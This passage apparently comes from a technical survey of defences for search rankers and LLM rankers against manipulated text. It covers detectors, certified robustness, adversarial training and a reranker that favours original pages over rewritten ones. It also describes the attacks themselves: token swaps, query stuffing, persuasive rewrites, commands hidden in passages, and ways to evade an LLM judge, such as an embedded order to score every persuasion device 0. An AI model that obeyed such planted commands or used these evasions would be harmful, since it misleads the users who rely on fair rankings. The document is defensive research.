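| RoBERTa, trained on all three | 99.6% | 99.9% | 93.6% | 1.6% |
| Grammar, threshold set on PRADA | 83.2% | 82.1% | 38.8% | 21.6% |

Each version of RoBERTa evidently learned to detect one attack method rather than manipulation in general. The grammar detector performed better on an attack it had not been tuned on, but it also flagged about a fifth of the unedited passages.

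False alarms matter more in a real ranking than in this balanced test, because most candidates are unedited. Chen and colleagues put up to three edited passages among BM25's top 1,000 for each query, removed everything a detector flagged, and had MiniLM rank the rest. The attacks alone lowered the mean reciprocal rank from 0.392 to 0.360. Adding the perplexity filter lowered it further to 0.273, because the filter flags 26% of unedited passages and so discards about 260 of them per query, sometimes including the relevant one. The term-spam and grammar detectors also reduced ranking quality more than the attacks did. When the researchers tuned the three detectors' thresholds for ranking quality, the best settings removed almost no passages.

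The RoBERTa detector restored ranking quality to 0.385. Giving it the query as well as the passage raised its accuracy on the balanced test from 98.0% to 99.4%, but ranking quality fell to 0.356, below the level with no defence. Edited passages resemble the query, so this detector probably learned to treat a close match as a sign of manipulation, even though relevant passages match the query too.

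### Looking for persuasion

*SCI-Defense*, first released in May 2026, is a detector for LLM rankers that looks for persuasion instead of odd wording. An LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini, reads each product description or web page and scores it from 0 to 1 on five devices: appeals to authority, claims of popularity, urgency, attacks on competitors, and a narrative that leads the reader to choose the product. The scores s₁ to s₅ are combined as

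S = max(Σ wⱼ · sⱼ, b(m))

where the weights wⱼ add up to 1 and m is the highest of the five scores. The function b(m) equals 0.5 + 0.6 · (m − 0.65) when m is at least 0.65, and 0 otherwise. The system flags any text for which S reaches 0.55.

Suppose the only device on the travel agency's page is an attack on rival agencies. If the judge scores it 0.8, the device adds only 0.16 to the sum because its weight is 0.2, but b(m) is 0.59 and the system flags the page. At 0.7, b(m) is 0.53 and the page passes. Because the judge scores in steps of 0.1, the outcome nearly always depends on whether one device reaches 0.8. An operator can therefore tell a seller which device caused the flag.

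Two smaller checks cover attacks that contain no persuasion. One measures perplexity in windows of ten tokens, to catch a short garbled string inside a long, natural description. The other looks for text that seems padded to match the query, with an unusually high density of query words, specifications and suggested uses. The system moves flagged items to the bottom of the ranking.

SCI-Defense's developers tested it on 1,152 texts written by CORE, the method that revises a description after seeing how it ranks. Half the texts imitate a chain of reasoning and half imitate customer reviews. GPT-4o-mini ranked each target against about nine other products or web pages. SCI-Defense flagged 89.6% of the reasoning texts and 96.2% of the reviews. It also flagged 1.2% of 5,754 unedited texts, a rate that would wrongly flag 12,000 listings in a catalogue of a million honest ones. The share of attacked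 items that reached the top three fell from 57% to 6.7%. Detection was much weaker on web pages, at 50% for reasoning texts and 77% for reviews, probably because an argument for an informational page sounds less like a sales pitch.

The developers also tried changing every description before ranking. On 240 attacks, paraphrasing the descriptions with an LLM reduced the share of targets in the top three from 48.7% to 7.9%, and truncating each description to 500 characters reduced it to 5.0%. SCI-Defense reduced it to 0.4%. It also did less harm to honest sellers. It pushed 0.6% of honest items out of the top three, compared with 4.0% for paraphrasing and 4.5% for truncation.

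A much simpler detector, which flags any text longer than 3,437 characters, did nearly as well on the main test. It caught 87.2% of the reasoning texts and 80.2% of the reviews, with about the same false positive rate. It works because CORE's texts are long. The whole attacked description has a median length of 4,444 characters, compared with 1,240 for unattacked ones.

### When attackers write differently

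An attacker who knew about a length limit would write shorter text, so the developers used three methods to cut the attacked descriptions to the length of unmanipulated ones. The shortened versions reached the top three in 17.5% to 19% of cases, compared with 51% at full length and about 7% for products with no attack. SCI-Defense stopped only 25 of the 197 shortened attacks that succeeded. A looser threshold, which flagged 2.5% of unedited texts, would have stopped 88 of them.

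GPT-4o-mini also wrote six other kinds of short addition, each tested on 120 products.

| Added text | Flagged | Raised the product's rank |
|---|---|---|
| Invented authorities | 100% | 19.2% |
| Invented popularity | 100% | 20.8% |
| Extra specifications | 30.8% | 19.2% |
| Several mild forms of persuasion | 25.8% | 21.7% |
| Search keywords | 25.0% | 36.7% |
| A list of every possible use | 0.8% | 17.5% |

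Adding keywords raised the most products in the rankings, and the detection system missed three quarters of them. It also missed nearly all rewrites in an authoritative tone, and GEO-BENCH's judge often missed these too. The persuasion judge flagged none of 1,776 published StealthRank texts, and the perplexity check caught 22%.

None of these tests gave the attacker access to the detector. The shortened texts, for instance, were cut from longer ones rather than written to be short. An attacker could add the judge's scores to CORE's feedback and search for a description that ranks well while keeping every device's score below 0.8. The developers leave that test to future work.

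The same model wrote the attacks, ranked the products and judged the text, which might have made the attacks easier to recognize. A second judge, GPT-4o, agreed with it on 98.9% of flags, but GPT-4o comes from the same model family. One developer is affiliated with TopCited.ai, a company that already uses SCI-Defense, so an independent test would be valuable.

### A guarantee against synonym swaps

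A detector can fail against an unforeseen attack. In *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Ranking Attack for Neural Ranking Models*, Wu and colleagues instead tried to prove that no edit of a given class can succeed. They call a ranker certified top-K robust on a ranked list if no permitted edit can move a document from outside the top K into it. The permitted edits replace words with synonyms from a fixed set for each word, and the proof allows the attacker to replace every word.

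Checking every version of a document that an attacker could produce is impossible, so randomized smoothing changes how the ranker computes scores. It makes many copies of the document, randomly replaces words in each copy with similar words, and averages the copies' scores. If an attacker changes "quick" to "rapid", the average changes little because both words have mostly the same random replacements.

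For each word w, let o_w be the smallest share of random replacements that w has in common with any of its synonyms. If f̄ is the averaged score, which lies between 0 and 1, then every permitted edit d′ of a document d satisfies

f̄(q, d′) ≤ f̄(q, d) + o_d, where o_d = 1 − Π o_w

The product runs over the words that the attacker may replace. The top K is safe if

f̄(q, d_K) − f̄(q, d_{K+1}) > max o_d

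where d_K and d_{K+1} are the documents in places K and K + 1, and the maximum is over all documents below the top K. If the tenth document leads the eleventh by more than any edit can add, nothing below can overtake it.

Long texts make this condition hard to meet. In a hypothetical example, a passage has 58 words, the MS MARCO average, and each word shares 99% of its replacements with its least similar synonym. Multiplying these overlaps across all 58 words gives 0.99⁵⁸, or about 0.56, so an edit might raise the score by up to 0.44, and the scores of neighbouring documents rarely differ by that much.

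With BERT, the researchers could certify the top ten for only 3.0% of 200 document queries and 9.5% of 200 passage queries. They could certify first place alone for 15.5% and 14.0%, respectively. Every certificate has a margin of statistical error because the method estimates each average from 1,000 random copies. Even when there was no attack, smoothing lowered the mean reciprocal rank on documents from 0.443 to 0.364.

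The study also reports that PRADA's success rate on documents fell from 96.7% to 40.0%, but the second figure covers only the six of 200 queries (3.0%) that have a certificate. PRADA can still succeed on those queries because an attack counts as a success if it raises a document by just one place, while the certificate only keeps documents out of the top ten. The guarantee also doesn't cover added text, such as a pasted copy of the query, an inserted sentence or a trigger.

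### Training for a stable order

Liu and colleagues, in *Perturbation-Invariant Adversarial Training for Neural Ranking Models*, give up the guarantee and aim for better results in practice. They divide a ranker's error under attack into two parts:

R_rob = R_nat + R_bdy

The natural ranking error, R_nat, is the share of unedited documents that the ranker ranks incorrectly. The boundary ranking error, R_bdy, is the share that it ranks correctly but that a permitted edit could move. Ordinary training reduces only the natural error, so an accurate ranker can still be easy to attack.

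Measuring the boundary error directly would require knowing the right place of every document, which MS MARCO's labels don't provide. However, the boundary error can't be larger than the share of documents that an edit can move at all, whether or not they started in the right place. To reduce that share, the researchers need only compare the ranker's order before and after an edit, which takes no labels. Their training minimizes

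L = λ · L_nat + (1 − λ) · L_adv

where λ, set to 0.5, balances accuracy against stability. For each query, the natural loss is

L_nat = −log [ exp f(q, d⁺) / (exp f(q, d⁺) + Σ exp f(q, d⁻)) ]

where d⁺ is the relevant passage and the d⁻ are irrelevant ones. It falls as the relevant passage's score rises above the others. The adversarial loss has three versions. In the one based on a ranking method called ListMLE, it is

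L_adv = −log Πⱼ [ exp f′ⱼ / Σ_{k≥j} exp f′ₖ ]

where f′ⱼ is the score, after the attack, of the passage that was in place j before it. The product is the probability of drawing the old order from the new scores.

In an invented example, three pages score 2, 1 and 0, and the travel agency's page is last. The adversarial loss is 0.72 if an edit leaves that page's score at 0, but 2.81 if the edit raises it to 2.5. Training reduces the loss by pushing the edited page's score back down.

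The researchers generated training examples with PRADA, attacking ten passages for each of 100,000 queries. They then tested BERT on 1,000 other queries, with nine attacked passages per query.

| Training | Reciprocal rank, no attack | Reciprocal rank, attacked | Attacked passages that rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.383 | 0.323 | 92.1% |
| Random synonyms added to the training data | 0.371 | 0.332 | 63.2% |
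| Randomized smoothing | 0.320 | 0.303 | 56.9% |
| PRADA passages added to the training data | 0.374 | 0.345 | 55.1% |
| Perturbation-invariant, ListNet version | 0.389 | 0.373 | 36.1% |
| Perturbation-invariant, ListMLE version | 0.391 | 0.371 | 38.3% |

The new training made BERT more stable without making it less accurate, but more than a third of the attacked passages still rose in the ranking. Both training and testing used synonym swaps, and Liu and colleagues leave other attacks to future work. The success rate for randomized smoothing again covers only certified queries.

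### Training against one attack and testing on another

In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) tested whether training against one kind of attack protects against others. They trained dense retrievers, rerankers and reward models, which score a chatbot's answers so that developers can train it to give better ones. They built the rerankers from Qwen3-0.6B, a small LLM, by replacing the layer that produces words with one that produces a score. These trained rankers don't follow instructions, so the experiment doesn't test attacks that use commands.

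Three of the five attacks change existing text. One makes simple edits, such as deleting letters or duplicating words. The other two swap tokens, one using HotFlip's gradients and the other using suggestions from a language model. The attacker tries 256 versions of the text per step for up to 512 steps, and succeeds if an irrelevant passage ranks first or a rejected answer outscores the preferred one. The remaining two attacks inject content. One inserts an unrelated sentence into a relevant passage or a preferred answer, and succeeds if the score rises at all. The other inserts the query into an irrelevant passage, and succeeds if the passage ranks first.

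Training on simple edits, HotFlip swaps or inserted sentences adds a penalty to the usual loss:

w · max(0, f(q, d′) − f(q, d))²

The penalty is zero unless the edited text d′ outscores the original d, and w sets the penalty's strength. For inserted queries, the penalty applies when an irrelevant passage containing the inserted query outscores a relevant one. Another method, projected gradient descent (PGD), shifts the token vectors slightly in the direction that most increases the loss and trains the model on the result. Paraphrase training teaches the model to give a text and its paraphrase similar scores. The combined method uses every method except paraphrase training.

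The table gives the results for rerankers. For the first three attacks, it shows the success rate, with the average number of steps in brackets. A failed attack counts as 512 steps. The last column is average nDCG@10 on ordinary searches.

| Training | Simple edits | HotFlip swaps | Language-model swaps | Sentence inserted | Query inserted | nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.2% (122) | 97.9% (62) | 93.8% (88) | 21.1% | 3.08% | 0.615 |
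| Simple edits | 75.6% (270) | 95.2% (106) | 90.7% (115) | 23.0% | 3.05% | 0.621 |
| HotFlip swaps | 85.2% (202) | 88.3% (178) | 91.4% (111) | 21.8% | 2.96% | 0.615 |
| PGD | 91.1% (168) | 97.6% (76) | 94.9% (91) | 20.1% | 3.29% | 0.622 |
| Content injection | 96.2% (112) | 100% (52) | 95.9% (83) | 0.20% | 0.03% | 0.619 |
| Paraphrases | 95.9% (114) | 98.3% (55) | 94.5% (88) | 21.1% | 2.57% | 0.623 |
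| Combined | 80.8% (273) | 94.5% (151) | 92.4% (116) | 0.32% | 0.03% | 0.624 |

Training on HotFlip swaps barely changed the results for content injection. Training on injections cut the success rate of inserted sentences from 21.1% to 0.2%, but made the ranker slightly more vulnerable to HotFlip swaps. The combined method helped against all five attacks, although the specialized methods were sometimes better against the attacks they targeted. None of the methods lowered search quality.

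Retrievers and reward models show some differences.

| Model and training | Simple edits | HotFlip swaps | Language-model swaps | Sentence inserted | Query inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever, ordinary | 99.7% (63) | 100% (16) | 100% (34) | 31.2% | 4.31% |
| Retriever, HotFlip swaps | 99.7% (66) | 100% (18) | 100% (35) | 30.2% | 3.74% |
| Retriever, content injection | 99.3% (64) | 100% (16) | 100% (34) | 10.2% | 1.70% |
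| Retriever, combined | 93.5% (163) | 100% (24) | 100% (44) | 10.4% | 1.28% |
| Reward model, ordinary | 93.3% (98) | 95.3% (94) | 99.3% (49) | 2.33% | – |
| Reward model, HotFlip swaps | 73.7% (226) | 68.3% (258) | 97.0% (76) | 2.04% | – |
| Reward model, content injection | 85.0% (163) | 92.0% (142) | 97.7% (74) | 0.03% | – |
| Reward model, combined | 62.7% (276) | 64.7% (272) | 97.0% (83) | 0.03% | – |

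Retrievers were the hardest to protect, with one in ten unrelated sentences still raising a passage's score after injection training. Reward models were the only type that injection training also clearly protected against token swaps.

Training a chatbot with a reward model is somewhat like attacking that reward model, because training favours any answer that scores high, even if the score is undeserved. Tamber and colleagues therefore trained one version of Llama-3.1-8B with an ordinary reward model and another with a more robust one. In one comparison, an LLM judge preferred answers from the version trained with the robust reward model 46.3% of the time and answers from the other version 42.6%, a small but statistically significant difference.

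### Why the number of steps matters

Training rerankers on HotFlip's token swaps nearly tripled the average number of steps the attack took, from 62 to 178, but lowered its success rate only from 97.9% to 88.3%. Against every retriever, HotFlip succeeded 100% of the time. Almost any attack eventually succeeds when it is allowed 512 steps, so the success rate alone understates the benefit of training, because it doesn't distinguish a model that fails at once from one that resists for a long time. A small step budget, however, can make an unprotected model look safe.

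The extra work may determine whether a real attack is practical. Testing 256 versions per step for 178 steps takes about 45,600 scores from the ranker. A website owner could not collect nearly that many from a live search engine, so the attacker would need a surrogate model.

The number of steps is a limited measure because an attack with more than a hundred edits could replace most of a short passage, and the result may no longer be the same passage in any useful sense. The success rates also can't be compared across attacks. A rate of 0.2% for inserted sentences means that they almost never raise a relevant passage's score, but the passage could still stay in the top ten with an advertisement in it.

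### Teaching a reranker to prefer the original page

Persuasive rewriting is harder to train against, because good pages also contain statistics and citations. In *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (September 2026), Li, Shao and colleagues adapted a reranker to prefer a page's original version over its rewritten one. Their system, GEO Defender, reranks ten web pages and passes the top five to an LLM, which writes an answer with citations.

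The researchers kept the weights of Qwen3-Reranker-0.6B fixed and trained a small set of added weights. They turned the scores of the ten pages into probabilities π that add up to 1, and measured how training changes each page's share:

r(q, d) = log [π_new(d) / π_old(d)]

For a preferred page d_w and a less preferred page d_l, the loss is

−log σ(β · [r(q, d_w) − r(q, d_l)])

This loss has the same form as the one that trained CRAFT to write better attacks, but d_l is always the rewritten page, and d_w is either its original, d⁺, or another relevant, unmanipulated page, d_b. A third term, (r(q, d⁺) − r(q, d_b))², penalizes training that changes the scores of d⁺ and d_b by different amounts. The full loss is a weighted sum of the three terms.

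In an invented example, the old reranker gives the travel agency's original page a probability of 0.20 and the rewritten page 0.40. If training changes these to 0.25 and 0.10, r is 0.22 for the original and −1.39 for the rewrite, so the loss falls.

The defence was built from only 36 examples, produced by three rewriting methods, and tested on 616 examples from seven methods. The attack success rate here is the share of answers that use the rewritten page as a source, not the page's rank. With GPT-5.5 writing the answers, the adapted reranker alone reduced the rate from 45.5% to 10.1%, and the answers used slightly more of the honest evidence. Adding guidance for the answering LLM, which another LLM had written from earlier successes and failures, reduced the rate to 5.0%. Across five LLMs, the full system reduced the rate from 50.3% to 6.2%, while a perplexity filter left it at 50.0%.

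The defence also worked on the four unseen rewriting methods, although less consistently on two of them. It transferred better than Chen and colleagues' learned detectors did, perhaps because all seven methods target the same LLM preferences.

The benchmark treats every rewritten page as an attack, even though the rewrites keep the facts of the original. It has no category for pages that an honest author polished with the same tools, and the adapted reranker might demote those too. The main results also omit how often answers cited the same pages before rewriting, which readers would need to judge whether the reranker overcorrects. If a page deserved a citation in 30% of answers and gets one in 6%, the reranker has demoted it too far.

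### What might protect an LLM ranker from commands

None of these studies tested a defence against commands like those Qian and colleagues hid in passages. Trained rankers don't need one. Several defences are plausible for LLM rankers, but most of the evidence for them comes from other tasks.

An operator could separate instructions from data by putting each document between markers and telling the LLM to treat everything inside as text to judge. Developers could also train the model to ignore requests that appear there. Both defenses would address the weakness that Qian and colleagues described, but neither that team nor Yin and colleagues tested them for ranking. In the nearest available test, Li and colleagues warned the answering LLM to scrutinize sources that might be manipulated, which lowered the average attack success rate only from 50.3% to 47.0%. With GPT-5.5 the rate fell further,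 to 36.4%, but the answers also used much less honest evidence. Similarly, a cautious prompt made GPT-4o's ordinary grades less accurate when it served as a relevance judge. These attacks contained no commands, so a warning might work better against text with explicit commands.

A filter could also check text for commands before ranking it. *SCI-Defense* mentions DataSentinel, a detector for instructions hidden in data, but doesn't test it. Cutting every description to 500 characters would remove a command at the end of a long page, where it usually does the most damage, but an attacker could move the command to the front.

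For LLM rankers, the closest equivalent of the training methods above is fine-tuning on injected examples. The perturbation-invariant loss could be adapted to a listwise LLM ranker by inserting a command into one document and training the model to produce the same ranking as it did without the command. None of the ranking studies above tried this. Results on trained rankers suggest that it might work well against the kinds of commands used in training but poorly against new ones. Instruction training may contribute to Flan-T5's resistance to commands, but the cause is unknown.

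Judging documents one at a time would limit the damage, because a command could change only the grade of its own page. An attacker could still ask for the highest grade. Tamber and Lin's relevance judges worked this way and resisted queries pasted into unrelated passages, but the two main studies of commands tested only pairwise, setwise and listwise prompts. For question answering, Li and colleagues describe RobustRAG, which limits the effect of a few bad passages by processing each retrieved passage separately and combining the answers.

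SCI-Defense's judge scores one candidate at a time and faces the same risk as a pointwise ranker. A seller who knew about the judge could add an instruction to score every persuasion device 0. The developers assumed that attackers don't know about the defence, so they didn't test this attack.
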